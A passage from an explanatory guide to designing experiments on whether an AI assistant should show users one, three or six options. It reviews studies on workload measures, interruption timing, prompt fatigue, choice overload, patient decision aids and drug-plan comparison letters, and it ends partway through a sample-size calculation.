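The plain average is the "raw" score. In the original method, people also pick, from each of the 15 possible pairs of subscales, the one that contributed more to their workload. Suppose they pick mental demand five times, effort four times, performance three times, frustration twice, temporal demand once and physical demand never. Weighting by these counts gives 31.0 for the single laptop and 34.7 for the three, so the options now appear to add to the workload. Researchers generally prefer the raw score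 because it is quicker and, as *Just Like This* (2026) notes, usually correlates closely with the weighted one. Either is acceptable if the experimenter chooses it in advance and reports all six subscales.

The performance item is easy to score backwards. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) words it as "How successful were you", with answers from 1 (low) to 10 (high). Unless the experimenter reverses those answers, people who did well will appear to have had a heavier load.

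### When ten answers seem no harder than one

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), 19 people read GPT-4's answers to one of four questions, such as who invented the lightbulb. Each person saw one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with the similarities highlighted, in varying order, and filled in the Task Load Index after each. The researchers found no significant difference in load.

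They suggest that people may not have engaged with all ten answers thoroughly enough for their scores to rise. They also mention that the study may have been too small and the answers too similar. The time limits support the first explanation. People had up to two minutes for the single answer and up to four for the ten without highlighting, or at most 24 seconds per answer on average. Participants had also answered the question themselves beforehand and then saw it again in every condition, so by the last condition they had little left to work out.

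A low load score therefore means little without evidence that people looked at the options. An experimenter can log whether people scrolled to the third laptop and opened its details, or track their eyes, as Swoopes and her co-authors plan to do next. A simpler check is to ask at the end which laptop had replaceable memory, without warning people, since a warning would make them read more carefully. If most people can answer and the load is still low, the options were probably easy to compare. If most can't, the load was probably low because they ignored two of the laptops.

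Load and engagement figures, like decision accuracy, should cover everyone assigned to each arm, including people who ignored the options.

### Estimating load from the conversation

The Task Load Index is also poorly suited to tracking effort during a long task, because each questionnaire interrupts the user again. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated load from chat transcripts instead. They gave 34 finance professionals up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer with help from GPT-4o. Other experts then graded the professionals' reports on 101 subtasks.

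The researchers distinguished the difficulty of the work (intrinsic load) from the avoidable effort of handling poorly organised information (extraneous load). They estimated extraneous load from how badly the model's responses matched the subtask the person was working on. An increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a drop in quality of nearly half a point on a scale from 0 to 5, about three times the drop for intrinsic load. Of the behaviours they examined, the model switching to a subtask the person hadn't asked about was the strongest predictor of poor work.

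If this applies to shopping, showing three laptops to someone who asked for one should do little harm, while adding a docking station and an insurance plan could do more harm. But Lepine and colleagues didn't randomly vary what the model said. Someone who understands the valuation poorly may write muddled prompts, get scattered replies and hand in a weak report, even if the replies did no harm. The scores also describe the text, and nobody asked participants how hard they were finding the work. An experiment that randomly added unrelated suggestions to some replies would test the causal claim directly.

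### What a higher acceptance rate does not show

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports a two-month trial of when to show code suggestions. Of the 25 researchers and developers invited, nine used the tool enough to be included. The tool first showed suggestions after every keystroke, then after a fixed pause, and finally after a pause that adapted to each developer. If a developer had rejected most suggestions in the last minute, the tool waited longer before showing the next one, up to 1.4 seconds during ordinary coding and 1.6 seconds during debugging.

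| | No delay | Fixed delay | Adaptive delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 5,460 | 1,225 | 1,032 |
| Suggestions accepted | 267 (4.9%) | 189 (15.4%) | 192 (18.6%) |
| Rejected within 0.3 seconds, as a share of all suggestions | 8.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The fixed delay had already produced 10.5 of the 13.7 percentage points in the often-cited rise from 4.9% to 18.6%. The evidence that adapting the delay helped further is weak. The reported p-value of 0.045 assumes the suggestions were independent, but they came from only nine people. The phases also ran one after another, so developers' projects and habits may have changed in between. The fixed delays ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, while the adaptive ones never went below 0.8, so a longer fixed delay might have worked as well.

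Even a real increase in the acceptance rate doesn't show that developers got more useful help. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions and the developer accepts five. A delay then removes 75 of them, including one the developer would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 5% to 16%, but the developer gets four useful suggestions instead of five. That could still be a good trade, because the delay also removes 74 pointless interruptions, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether avoiding them is worth losing a useful suggestion.

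Al Awad and colleagues acknowledge that developers may accept code and rewrite it later, or reject correct code because they dislike its style. Similarly, someone choosing a laptop may accept one of three options just to clear the screen and get back to the proposal. Decision accuracy and the shortfall still measure whether they chose well.

The 0.3-second limit is a strict definition of an unread suggestion. Developers rejected about 95% of suggestions in the first phase, but they rejected fewer than one in ten that quickly. Three laptop descriptions take far longer to read than a line of code, so closing them within a second or two is a reasonable sign that the user didn't read them. The user may still have been right to close them, since someone who bought a laptop yesterday can tell from the heading alone that the options aren't useful. The measure also misses people who leave the options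 open and keep working, so the experimenter should count ignored prompts separately.

### Timing as part of the experiment

The assistant could show the three laptops before the user starts the proposal, between two sections, or in the middle of a sentence. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that interruptions at natural breaks disrupt people less than ones in the middle of a subtask.

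Studies of AI assistants provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The field study by Kuo and colleagues covered 15 developers and 229 unrequested offers of help over five working days. Developers engaged with 52% of offers that appeared after they had committed (saved and recorded) a finished piece of code, but 31% of those that appeared just after they had rejected an edit by the AI. The study did not randomise the timing, and the offers themselves also differed. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work also has a reason to refuse more of it, regardless of timing.

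Students in a study by Pu and colleagues said they were often thinking hard when they stopped typing, so idle moments were less suitable for interruptions than the researchers had expected. Running the program was a better sign that a student could be interrupted, and students engaged with about two-thirds of the messages it triggered.

Timing affects the benefit too, because late information may come after the assistant has done the wrong work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave AI agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different points. On one set of tasks, agents that weren't told the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, and learning it halfway through raised it to 44%. By 70% of the way through, it no longer helped. Details about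 where to find data stayed useful for longer. The study had no human users, so these figures measure the benefit of early information but not the burden of interrupting someone to provide it.

An experimenter can separate the effect of options from the effect of timing by randomising both. The table gives invented average times, in minutes, to write the proposal, excluding time spent looking at laptops. An uninterrupted group takes 30 minutes.

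| When the laptops appear | Single laptop | Three laptops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Between two sections | 31 | 32 | 1 |
| In mid-sentence | 32 | 36 | 4 |

An experimenter who tested only mid-sentence interruptions would conclude that showing users three laptops instead of one adds four minutes of work. Showing all three before the proposal avoids those extra minutes.

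The experimenter should prepare the laptops in advance so that everyone sees the same ones regardless of timing. The program can interrupt the mid-sentence group at a random moment while they are typing, and the between-sections group when they start a new heading. Some people will finish without writing a second heading, but they still count in their assigned group.

### Prompt fatigue takes weeks to appear

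After two months of seeing alternatives for every restaurant, flight and printer cartridge, a user may close them without looking. Researchers can't detect this prompt fatigue in a single session. People buy laptops too rarely to develop it, so a study needs an assistant people use for many kinds of request.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software developers who use AI agents at work said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar permission requests. They may keep approving requests out of habit or tiredness more than growing trust.

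Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest ones. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

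Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation for the fewer comments, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved and needed fewer. Experience also doesn't always make people passive. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, more often let it act without approval but also interrupted it more.

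An experimenter can test for fatigue by randomly assigning people to see options on every suitable request or on only one in five. After eight weeks, everyone gets the same set of options at the same kind of moment. If the people who saw options more often are less likely to read this set, frequent exposure has probably reduced their attention.

They may instead have learned which prompts are worth reading. To find out, the experimenter can mix in some prompts that an independent panel has rated as useful to that user and some it has rated as useless, with headings that give a fair idea of the content. These results are invented:

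| Prompts that people read | Useful | Useless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Week 8, if people are fatigued | 56% | 42% | 49% |
| Week 8, if people have learned to select | 78% | 20% | 49% |

The average falls to 49% in both cases, but only the fatigued users now miss many prompts that would have helped them.

Measurements of attention should still include people who switch the feature off, counted as reading nothing. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, note that repeated bad experiences can lead users to ignore an assistant's suggestions or disable them. In the field study by Kuo and colleagues, the share of offers that developers engaged with stayed stable over the five days, but the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8. Some developers may have been busy with other work. But if the most annoyed ones left first,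 engagement among those who remained would look steady even as more developers grew tired of the assistant.

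## Varying the number of options and setting benefit against cost

An experimenter who compares recommending one laptop with recommending three can't tell whether two or six would have worked better. The benefit of adding options may rise and then fall. Long, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, found this pattern in a field experiment on 1.6 million shoppers at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. The shoppers had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it within five minutes. Each then received a message showing that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, people were most likely to buy when the message showed two products. An experimenter who tested only two of these message sizes could have concluded either that adding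 options increases purchases or that it reduces them, depending on which two were compared.

Two products may not be the best number for shoppers, because the experiment measured whether they bought something, not whether it suited them. Shoppers who saw four products and bought nothing may have avoided a bad purchase. About two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who never started looking, so the longer message seems to have put many of them off before they compared any products.

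For the laptop assistant, sensible set sizes to test are one, three and six. As before, each larger set should contain the smaller one. The first set has only the top-ranked laptop, the second adds two distinct alternatives, and the third adds three more. Each laptop should come with the same amount of detail, so that six descriptions take about twice as long to read as three.

Studies should measure outcomes per person, not per option. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) analysed 3.4 million recommendations of research articles. Showing ten articles produced twice as many clicks as showing one, so each of the ten got about a fifth as many clicks as a single article. The paper suggests that users might quickly feel overloaded, but the click rate per article can fall without any overload, because a reader who needs two articles will click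 on two of the ten and ignore the rest.

### The dispute over choice overload

Psychologists call it "choice overload" when having more options makes people less likely to choose anything, or less satisfied with what they choose. In the best-known study, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table of either six or 24 exotic jams in an upscale grocery store and gave everyone who approached a $1 coupon. More people approached the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam with the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

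The larger display may have attracted casual visitors who never meant to buy jam, but they would explain a tenfold difference only if it attracted ten times as many people and none of the extra ones bought any. Iyengar and Lepper also found the effect in a laboratory, where people chose from six or 30 chocolates. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder, and they rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from six. When paid for taking part, 12% of the people who chose from 30 took chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of the other group.

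Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 people in total. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means overload. One of the 50 repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket and also found an effect of 0.02.

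The results varied more than chance alone would produce. In one experiment by Alexander Chernev, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The larger set had an effect of 0.72 in the direction of overload among the 43 people who had no clear idea of their ideal chocolate, and 0.36 in the opposite direction among the 45 who did. The average across both groups is about 0.17 in the direction of overload, which is not close to the effect in either group.

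Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, then combined 99 results covering 7,202 people and looked for conditions that make overload more likely. They found four, which might look like this for someone buying a laptop:

- The set is complex. No laptop is clearly best, and each has something that the others lack.
- The task is difficult. The descriptions are long, or the buyer has to decide quickly.
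- The buyer is unsure what they want.
- The buyer mainly wants to get the choice over with.

Once they took these conditions into account, Chernev and his co-authors found a significant overall effect, contrary to the earlier review. Both findings can be right, because if large sets harm people who don't know what they want and help people who do, the average depends on how many experiments of each kind researchers ran. Scheibehenne and colleagues had also found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences do better with more options. They found more overload in journal articles than in unpublished work, so a review that misses unpublished experiments will probably overstate the effect.

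The third condition is a problem for designers, because options are supposed to help people who are unsure what they want. But the sets in these experiments were mostly much larger than an assistant would show. In the 2010 review, the small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34, so six laptops would usually have counted as a small set. One of the comparisons closer to an assistant's range, between three and 12 red wines, involved 280 people and found no overload (an effect of −0.08). These experiments therefore give a reason to be careful about showing 30 laptops, but very little guidance on whether to show one, three or six.

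The amount of detail may matter as much as the number of options. In a pencil experiment included in the 2010 review, choosing from 30 pencils instead of six produced overload when the descriptions covered six attributes (0.81), but not when they covered one (−0.12). An experimenter who finds that six laptops are too many should therefore test shorter descriptions of all six before concluding that the number of options is the problem.

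### Long lists from ChatGPT

People may react differently to a long list when an AI wrote it. *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies run in early 2023. In the first, 265 people saw a screenshot of ChatGPT recommending 3, 10, 20 or 30 popular songs. Average satisfaction rose steadily with list length, from 4.32 to 4.86 out of 7. In the second, with 315 people, it rose from 4.74 for three songs to 5.17 for 60.

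In the third study, 440 people imagined planning a trip to Kyoto with recommendations from ChatGPT or from a friend who knew the city. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to visit the recommended places.

| Recommendations from | 3 places | 20 places | 70 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.84 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| A friend | 5.64 | 5.80 | 5.24 |

The friend's list became less appealing when it grew from 20 places to 70, but ChatGPT's did not. The rise in appeal of ChatGPT's list just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), and 70 places from ChatGPT were still less appealing than three from a friend. In the fourth study, satisfaction with ChatGPT's list barely changed when it grew from 10 places to 60 (5.00 and 4.96), while satisfaction with a travel website's list fell from 5.13 to 4.04.

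Kim and colleagues conclude that people generally preferred ChatGPT, especially when they wanted many options. The fifth study supports only the claim that ChatGPT is more popular when people want many options. Given a choice of where to get suggestions, 15% of people who wanted up to 50 picked ChatGPT, compared with 7% of those who wanted up to five. Most people in both groups picked the friend (69% and 81%).

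These studies are weak evidence against overload because participants rated lists without having to choose from them. People can admire a list of 60 songs without picking one, and someone going to Kyoto can visit a dozen places, but a laptop buyer has to reject all but one option. The studies do suggest that satisfaction with a list is a poor guide to how long it should be, since people may rate a long list highly without reading it.

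### Advice from one, three or five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how the number of AI advisers affects people's decisions. Of the 348 participants, 260 were in the comparison of one, three and five advisers. The other 88 saw three advisers with human names and faces, and these features made no significant difference to accuracy.

Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. They gave an answer, read the advisers' predictions and explanations, and then answered again. Every adviser was a simple statistical model that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations of each model's predictions.

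With three advisers, people got 73.7% of the income predictions right on average, compared with 70.6% with one. For the dating predictions, the median was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. These gains amount to one or two extra correct answers out of 50. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five advisers brought no further gain in any task, but each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the study could easily have missed a small gain.

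Three advisers can beat one because their mistakes partly cancel out. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

of the time. With five, the figure is about 84%. The real advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes probably overlapped and voting would have helped less.

People also didn't simply follow the majority. When the five advisers split three to two, seeing their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, perhaps because a close split is confusing. Unanimous advice could mislead people who were right at first. In the income task, they kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them.

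The tasks all had right answers, so the experiment doesn't test choices that depend on preferences. When three advisers agree about someone's income, their agreement is evidence of what it is, and three advisers are better than one because their mistakes cancel out. This doesn't apply to a choice of laptops, where showing several is useful because they differ and the best one depends on the user. The cancelling of mistakes therefore gives no reason to expect that showing three laptops is better than showing one, or that showing six is no better than showing three.

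### Is seeing three laptops worth the time?

Even if showing three laptops improves some people's choices, everyone who sees them pays in time. An experimenter can compare the two with a simple formula:

net value = (chance of a better choice × gain) − (chance of a worse choice × loss) − cost of time and interruption.

Suppose that showing three laptops instead of one leads 15% of people to make a better choice and 3% to make a worse one. Each better choice is worth $20 more to the user, and each worse one $20 less. Reading the extra descriptions and getting back to work takes 105 seconds, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. All of these inputs are invented. The time then costs 87.5 cents, and the net value per person is

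0.15 × $20 − 0.03 × $20 − $0.875 ≈ $1.53.

Among 1,000 people, 150 gain $20 each and 30 lose $20 each, for a net benefit of $2,400. The other 820 neither gain nor lose. The time spent by all 1,000 costs $875, which leaves $1,525.

The $20 is the difference in value between two choices, not the price of a laptop. If the assistant shows three printer cartridges and a better choice is worth only $2 more, the same percentages and time give a net value of about −$0.64. When the gain and the loss are equal, the stakes at which options break even are

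cost of time and interruption ÷ (chance of a better choice − chance of a worse one) = $0.875 ÷ 0.12 ≈ $7.30.

If the options are as likely to make a choice worse as better, no stakes are high enough.

The cost depends on how people value their time and what the interruption does. Someone who enjoys looking at laptops may not mind the 105 seconds. But if interrupting someone who is writing a proposal adds a 1-in-200 chance of a $100 mistake, the cost rises by 50 cents and the net value falls to about $1.03.

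A randomised experiment doesn't directly give the two chances in the formula. If decision accuracy is 60% with one laptop and 72% with three, the 12-point difference could mean that 15% of people chose better and 3% worse, or that 30% chose better and 18% worse. If a better choice gains as much as a worse one loses, the net value is the same in both cases. If a worse choice loses $40 and a better one gains $20, the first case is worth about $0.93 per person and the second about −$2.08.

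The experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring the shortfall in dollars, for example from the payments people name in the switching task. Subtracting the average shortfall with three laptops from the average with one gives the first two terms of the formula combined, so the experimenter doesn't need to know who would have chosen what.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. With 500 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference in accuracy is about 6 to 18 points, so the break-even stakes could be anywhere from about $5 to $14.

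### When six laptops are better than one but worse than three

The same calculation works for larger sets. In these invented results, users shown six laptops make good choices slightly more often than users shown three, but they spend much longer reading.

| | Three instead of one | Six instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice | 15% | 18% |
| Worse choice | 3% | 5% |
| Extra time | 105 seconds | 240 seconds |
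| Net value at stakes of $20 | $1.53 | $0.60 |
| Net value at stakes of $200 | $23.13 | $24.00 |

An experimenter who compared showing one laptop with showing six, without testing three, would find that six are worth showing when the stakes are $20, but would miss that three are better. Going from three to six raises the net share of people who choose better by one percentage point and takes another 135 seconds, worth about $1.13. The extra three laptops are worth showing only if the stakes exceed about $113.

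The table uses the same percentages at every level of stakes, which may be wrong. In the Alibaba experiment, going from two products to three or four reduced purchases more for expensive items than for cheap ones. The researchers suggest that people put off a choice when they expect to regret it. A laptop buyer with a lot to lose might therefore benefit most from a good set of options and also be the most likely to put off choosing. The experimenter has to test set sizes at several levels of stakes to find out, instead of multiplying one set of percentages by different amounts.

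### Who gains and who loses

Showing options can harm one group of users even when the average benefit is positive. Suppose, again with invented results, that the net value of $1.53 is the average across three groups of users who differ in how much they know about laptops.

| | Beginners | Some experience | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Better choice | 6% | 22% | 3% |
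| Worse choice | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Extra time | 165 seconds | 100 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Net value at stakes of $20 | −$2.38 | $3.37 | −$0.10 |
| Net value at stakes of $200 | −$11.38 | $41.17 | $3.50 |

People with some experience understand the differences between the laptops but hadn't thought about all of them, so they gain a lot from seeing the options. Experts already knew what they wanted, so the options are worth their time only when the stakes are high. Beginners more often choose worse, perhaps because they don't understand the specifications and pick the laptop with the biggest numbers. Higher stakes make the options look better on average but also increase the harm to beginners.

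Real beginners might not follow this pattern. The two reviews suggest that large sets are riskier for people without expertise or clear preferences. But *Choice overload*, an entry on a behavioural economics website, cites research by Hadar and Sood (2014) suggesting that shops should offer more choice for products people tend to feel ignorant about, such as wine, and less for products they feel knowledgeable about, such as soft drinks. How much people know and how much they think they know could have different effects, so the experimenter should measure both.

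The experimenter has to take both measurements before people see any laptops, because the options may teach people something or make them feel ignorant. The experimenter should also choose the groups in advance, for the same reason as the primary outcome. If beginners do choose worse with three laptops, the assistant could explain the specifications or show only two laptops, and a further experiment could test which works better.

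### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or staying silent

The net-value formula gives an average for a group, but an assistant has to decide what to do for one user at a time. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a rule for such decisions in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He applied the rule in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help people schedule meetings.

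The rule starts with the probability *p* that the user has a particular goal, given the evidence so far. The expected utility of acting is

*p* × (utility of acting if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of acting if they don't).

The expected utility of not acting has the same form. The assistant should act when *p* is high enough that acting has the higher expected utility. Horvitz also included a third option, opening a dialog with the user. A dialog is less useful than the right action but does less harm than the wrong one, so it can be the best choice when the assistant is unsure.

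Suppose a user has settled on a 14-inch laptop, but the assistant suspects from their calendar that they would want a lighter one. The assistant can recommend a light laptop, show three distinct laptops, or say nothing. Showing three laptops can serve as the dialog. The utilities below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | User would want a light laptop | User would not |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the light laptop | 1.0 | 0.2 |
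| Show three laptops | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Say nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If the probability is 50%, recommending the light laptop has an expected utility of 0.60, showing three has 0.75, and saying nothing has 0.65. Showing three is best when the probability is between about 38% and 71%. Below that range the assistant should say nothing, and above it the assistant should recommend the light laptop.

This range narrows as the interruption becomes more disruptive. If the user is writing a proposal and the interruption lowers the value of showing three laptops by 0.1 in both columns, the range shrinks to between 50% and about 57%. If it lowers the value by 0.2, showing three is never the best choice. A full calculation would also lower the value of the outright recommendation, which interrupts the user too, though for less time.

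Horvitz's rule and the net-value formula both subtract the expected value of one reply from that of another. The rule needs utilities, which a designer might have to guess without an experiment that measures how much people gain and lose from each reply. It also needs accurate probabilities. Of the users the assistant rates as 60% likely to want a light laptop, about 60% should want one.

That check is harder when people form their preferences while choosing. Someone scheduling a meeting has that goal before the assistant does anything, but someone buying a laptop may have no view about weight until they see the three laptops. The probability then has to refer to what the user would want after a fair look at the options, and the experimenter can estimate it only from similar people who have had that look. A simpler test is to randomly assign people to an assistant that always shows one laptop,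 always shows three, or follows the rule, and compare the average net value for each group.

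## Using trials in medicine and insurance to plan the size of a study

Before recruiting anyone, an experimenter has to guess how much difference showing alternatives will make, because detecting a small effect takes far more people than detecting a large one. The strongest randomised evidence for that guess comes from outside AI. Medical researchers have run hundreds of trials of materials that lay out a patient's options, and economists have run similar experiments with people choosing health insurance.

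### What decision aids do for patients

A patient decision aid states the decision, describes the options with evidence on their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 people. The trials covered 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for cancer. People in the comparison arms got usual care, which could mean general information, information on another topic or nothing.

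| Outcome | Average effect of the aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | +11.9 points | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | −10.0 points | −12.3 to −7.7 | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values (0 to 100) | −7.9 points | −9.7 to −6.0 | 55 |
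| Felt regret (0 to 100) | −1.2 points | −3.1 to 0.6 | 22 |
| Length of consultation, aid used beforehand | −3.0 minutes | −7.8 to 1.9 | 5 |
| Length of consultation, aid used during it | +1.5 minutes | 0.8 to 2.2 | 8 |

The large gain in knowledge is not surprising, since the aid usually contains the answers. The regret result is more informative because it rules out an average increase of more than about half a point. There is therefore little sign that showing patients the alternatives makes them regret their choice.

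Because each aid combines options, facts and help with values, these results don't show what listing the options does by itself. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, separately studied exercises in which patients rate, rank or discuss what matters to them. Across trials of 43 such exercises, using one reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). Exercises that calculate which option best fits a patient's ratings did better than the others. But if researchers judge the choice by similar ratings, these exercises come close to telling patients which answer will count as right.

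### How researchers decide whether a choice fits a patient's values

*A measure of informed choice* (Marteau, Dormandy and Michie, 2001) introduced the most common method of measuring whether a choice is informed, originally for screening tests in pregnancy. Women answer eight questions about what they know and four about their attitude to having the test, and the researchers record whether they have it. A choice counts as informed if the woman knows enough and either favours the test and has it, or is against it and declines.

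A score that requires both knowledge and consistency can rise even if choices fit people's values no better than before. Suppose an aid raises the share of patients who know enough from 40% to 70%, while the share who act on their attitude stays at 80%. If knowledge and consistency are unrelated, the share of informed, consistent choices rises from 32% to 56%, a ratio of 1.75, which is the same as in the review.

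An attitude to an option also differs slightly from a value. A desk worker who says that buying the light laptop is a good idea, and then buys it, would pass this test even if they never need to carry it.

Some researchers instead use the features a person cares about to work out which option that person should prefer. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* describes a trial about a hypothetical choice between surgery and a type of radiotherapy. In two of its groups, the researchers judged which treatment suited each person by the feature that person ranked highest, or second-highest if survival came first. They devised this scoring rule after collecting the data, which made it more likely that the rule would happen to favour one group.

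Different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same purchase. Suppose a buyer rates the importance of weight at 9 out of 10 and of price and ease of repair at 8 each, then buys the refurbished laptop. If only the top-rated feature counts, they should have bought the light one. But the refurbished laptop is the best of the three on both price and ease of repair, so if we add up the ratings of the features each laptop is best on, it scores 16 and the light one scores 9.

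As with laptops, it is best to ask patients what matters to them after they have seen the aid but before they choose, though the aid may still have influenced their answers.

Results vary widely because trials score the match between patients' choices and values in many ways. Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values*, found 11 trials with usable figures. The share of patients whose choice matched their values averaged 38% without a decision aid, with a range of 12% to 67%, and just under 50% with one. The eight trials that used the measure by Marteau and colleagues together showed a significant benefit, but the three that used other methods did not. In a trial covered by *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, 92.7% of the comparison group and 94.2% of the aid group made choices consistent with their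 values, so there was little room for the aid to improve on the comparison group's result.

Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Improving?*, reviewed 49 trials and found that 36 measured knowledge but only 12 measured whether choices matched values. Seven of the 12 measures had no cited earlier publication, and only one came with any evidence of validity.

The ratio of 1.75 is therefore a poor basis for planning a laptop study. It implies a rise of 9 percentage points from a starting rate of 12% and about 29 points from 38%, but a starting rate of 67% would give an impossible 117%. An experimenter needs an expected percentage for each arm, preferably from a pilot for the comparison arm. The switching task is also easier to defend than these scores, because buyers judge their own choices.

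### A letter that compared drug plans

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, covers prescription drugs through competing private plans. In *Comparison Friction* (2012), Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues tested whether people choose cheaper plans when someone does the comparison for them. They recruited patients aged 65 and over from a hospital system in Wisconsin, where 54 plans were available, and recorded which drugs each person took.

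Half the participants then received a letter with the predicted yearly cost of their current plan, the name of the cheapest plan for their drugs, and the amount they would save by switching. A printout listed the cost of every other plan. The comparison group received a letter with the address of the Medicare website, where they could get the same figures for free.

Of the people who received the comparison, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of those who didn't receive it. Predicted costs fell by an average of about $100 a year (5%) more in the group that received the comparison, including the many people who didn't switch. This is about a fifth of what people could have saved by moving to the cheapest plan. The savings in what people actually paid were similar, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

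This is good evidence that showing alternatives unasked can have a much larger effect than making them available on request. But the letter also recommended a plan, and 9% of those who got it switched to that plan, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The share who switched to any other plan was 20% with the letter and 15% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. So the experiment doesn't show how much people would have gained from the list without the recommendation.

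The participants were also atypical in that about half were college graduates, and more of them disliked their current plan than people in national samples did. But the savings were at least as large among participants without a degree, at $129 a year, so the result probably doesn't depend on participants being highly educated.

### Plan advice with and without a recommendation

*How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a later trial that separated the effect of the list from the effect of the advice. The trial randomly assigned 1,185 patients of a California medical group to one of three arms as they chose among 22 drug plans.

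- The control arm got reminders and links to public resources.
- The information arm got an online tool that imported each person's prescriptions and listed every plan with its predicted cost and quality rating.
- The advice arm got the same tool, with a score for each plan and the top three marked as recommended.

The tool listed the plans in the same order in both arms, highest-scoring first, so the order can't explain any difference between the arms.

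| | Control | Information | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | 28% | +1 point | +8 points |
| Reduction in expected cost | $112 | About $47 more | $94 more |
| Very satisfied with the process | 39% | +6 points | +8 points |

Only the advice arm had statistically significant effects, which is a reason to doubt that a list of options is enough. But the difference in switching between the two tools was significant only at the 10% level, and the information arm was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

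People in the advice arm were also 8 points more likely to spend over an hour choosing, yet they were more satisfied with the process. The extra time may not have felt like a burden, but it still counts as a drawback of the advice.

The help mostly reached people who needed it less. Only 4% of the 29,451 people invited joined the trial, and they tended to be younger, richer and more active users of their online medical records. From the trial's results, Bundorf and colleagues estimated that the tool would have increased switching by 3 to 4 percentage points more among people who didn't join than among those who did. These predictions are rough, but they suggest that a "show me more laptops" button would attract many people who already compare laptops carefully.

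About 80% of those given access to a tool used it. In the advice arm, users were 27 percentage points more likely to switch plans than non-users. Bundorf and colleagues attribute only 10 of those points to the tool. The other 17 arose because people who like to shop around were more likely to log in. Comparing users with non-users would therefore have given an effect nearly three times as large as their estimate.

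### The formula for sample size

Suppose the experimenter expects a share *p*₁ of one arm to choose accurately and a share *p*₂ of the other. With *n* people in each arm, the standard error of the difference is

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *n*).

At the usual 5% threshold, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random variation would push the result below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting it to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

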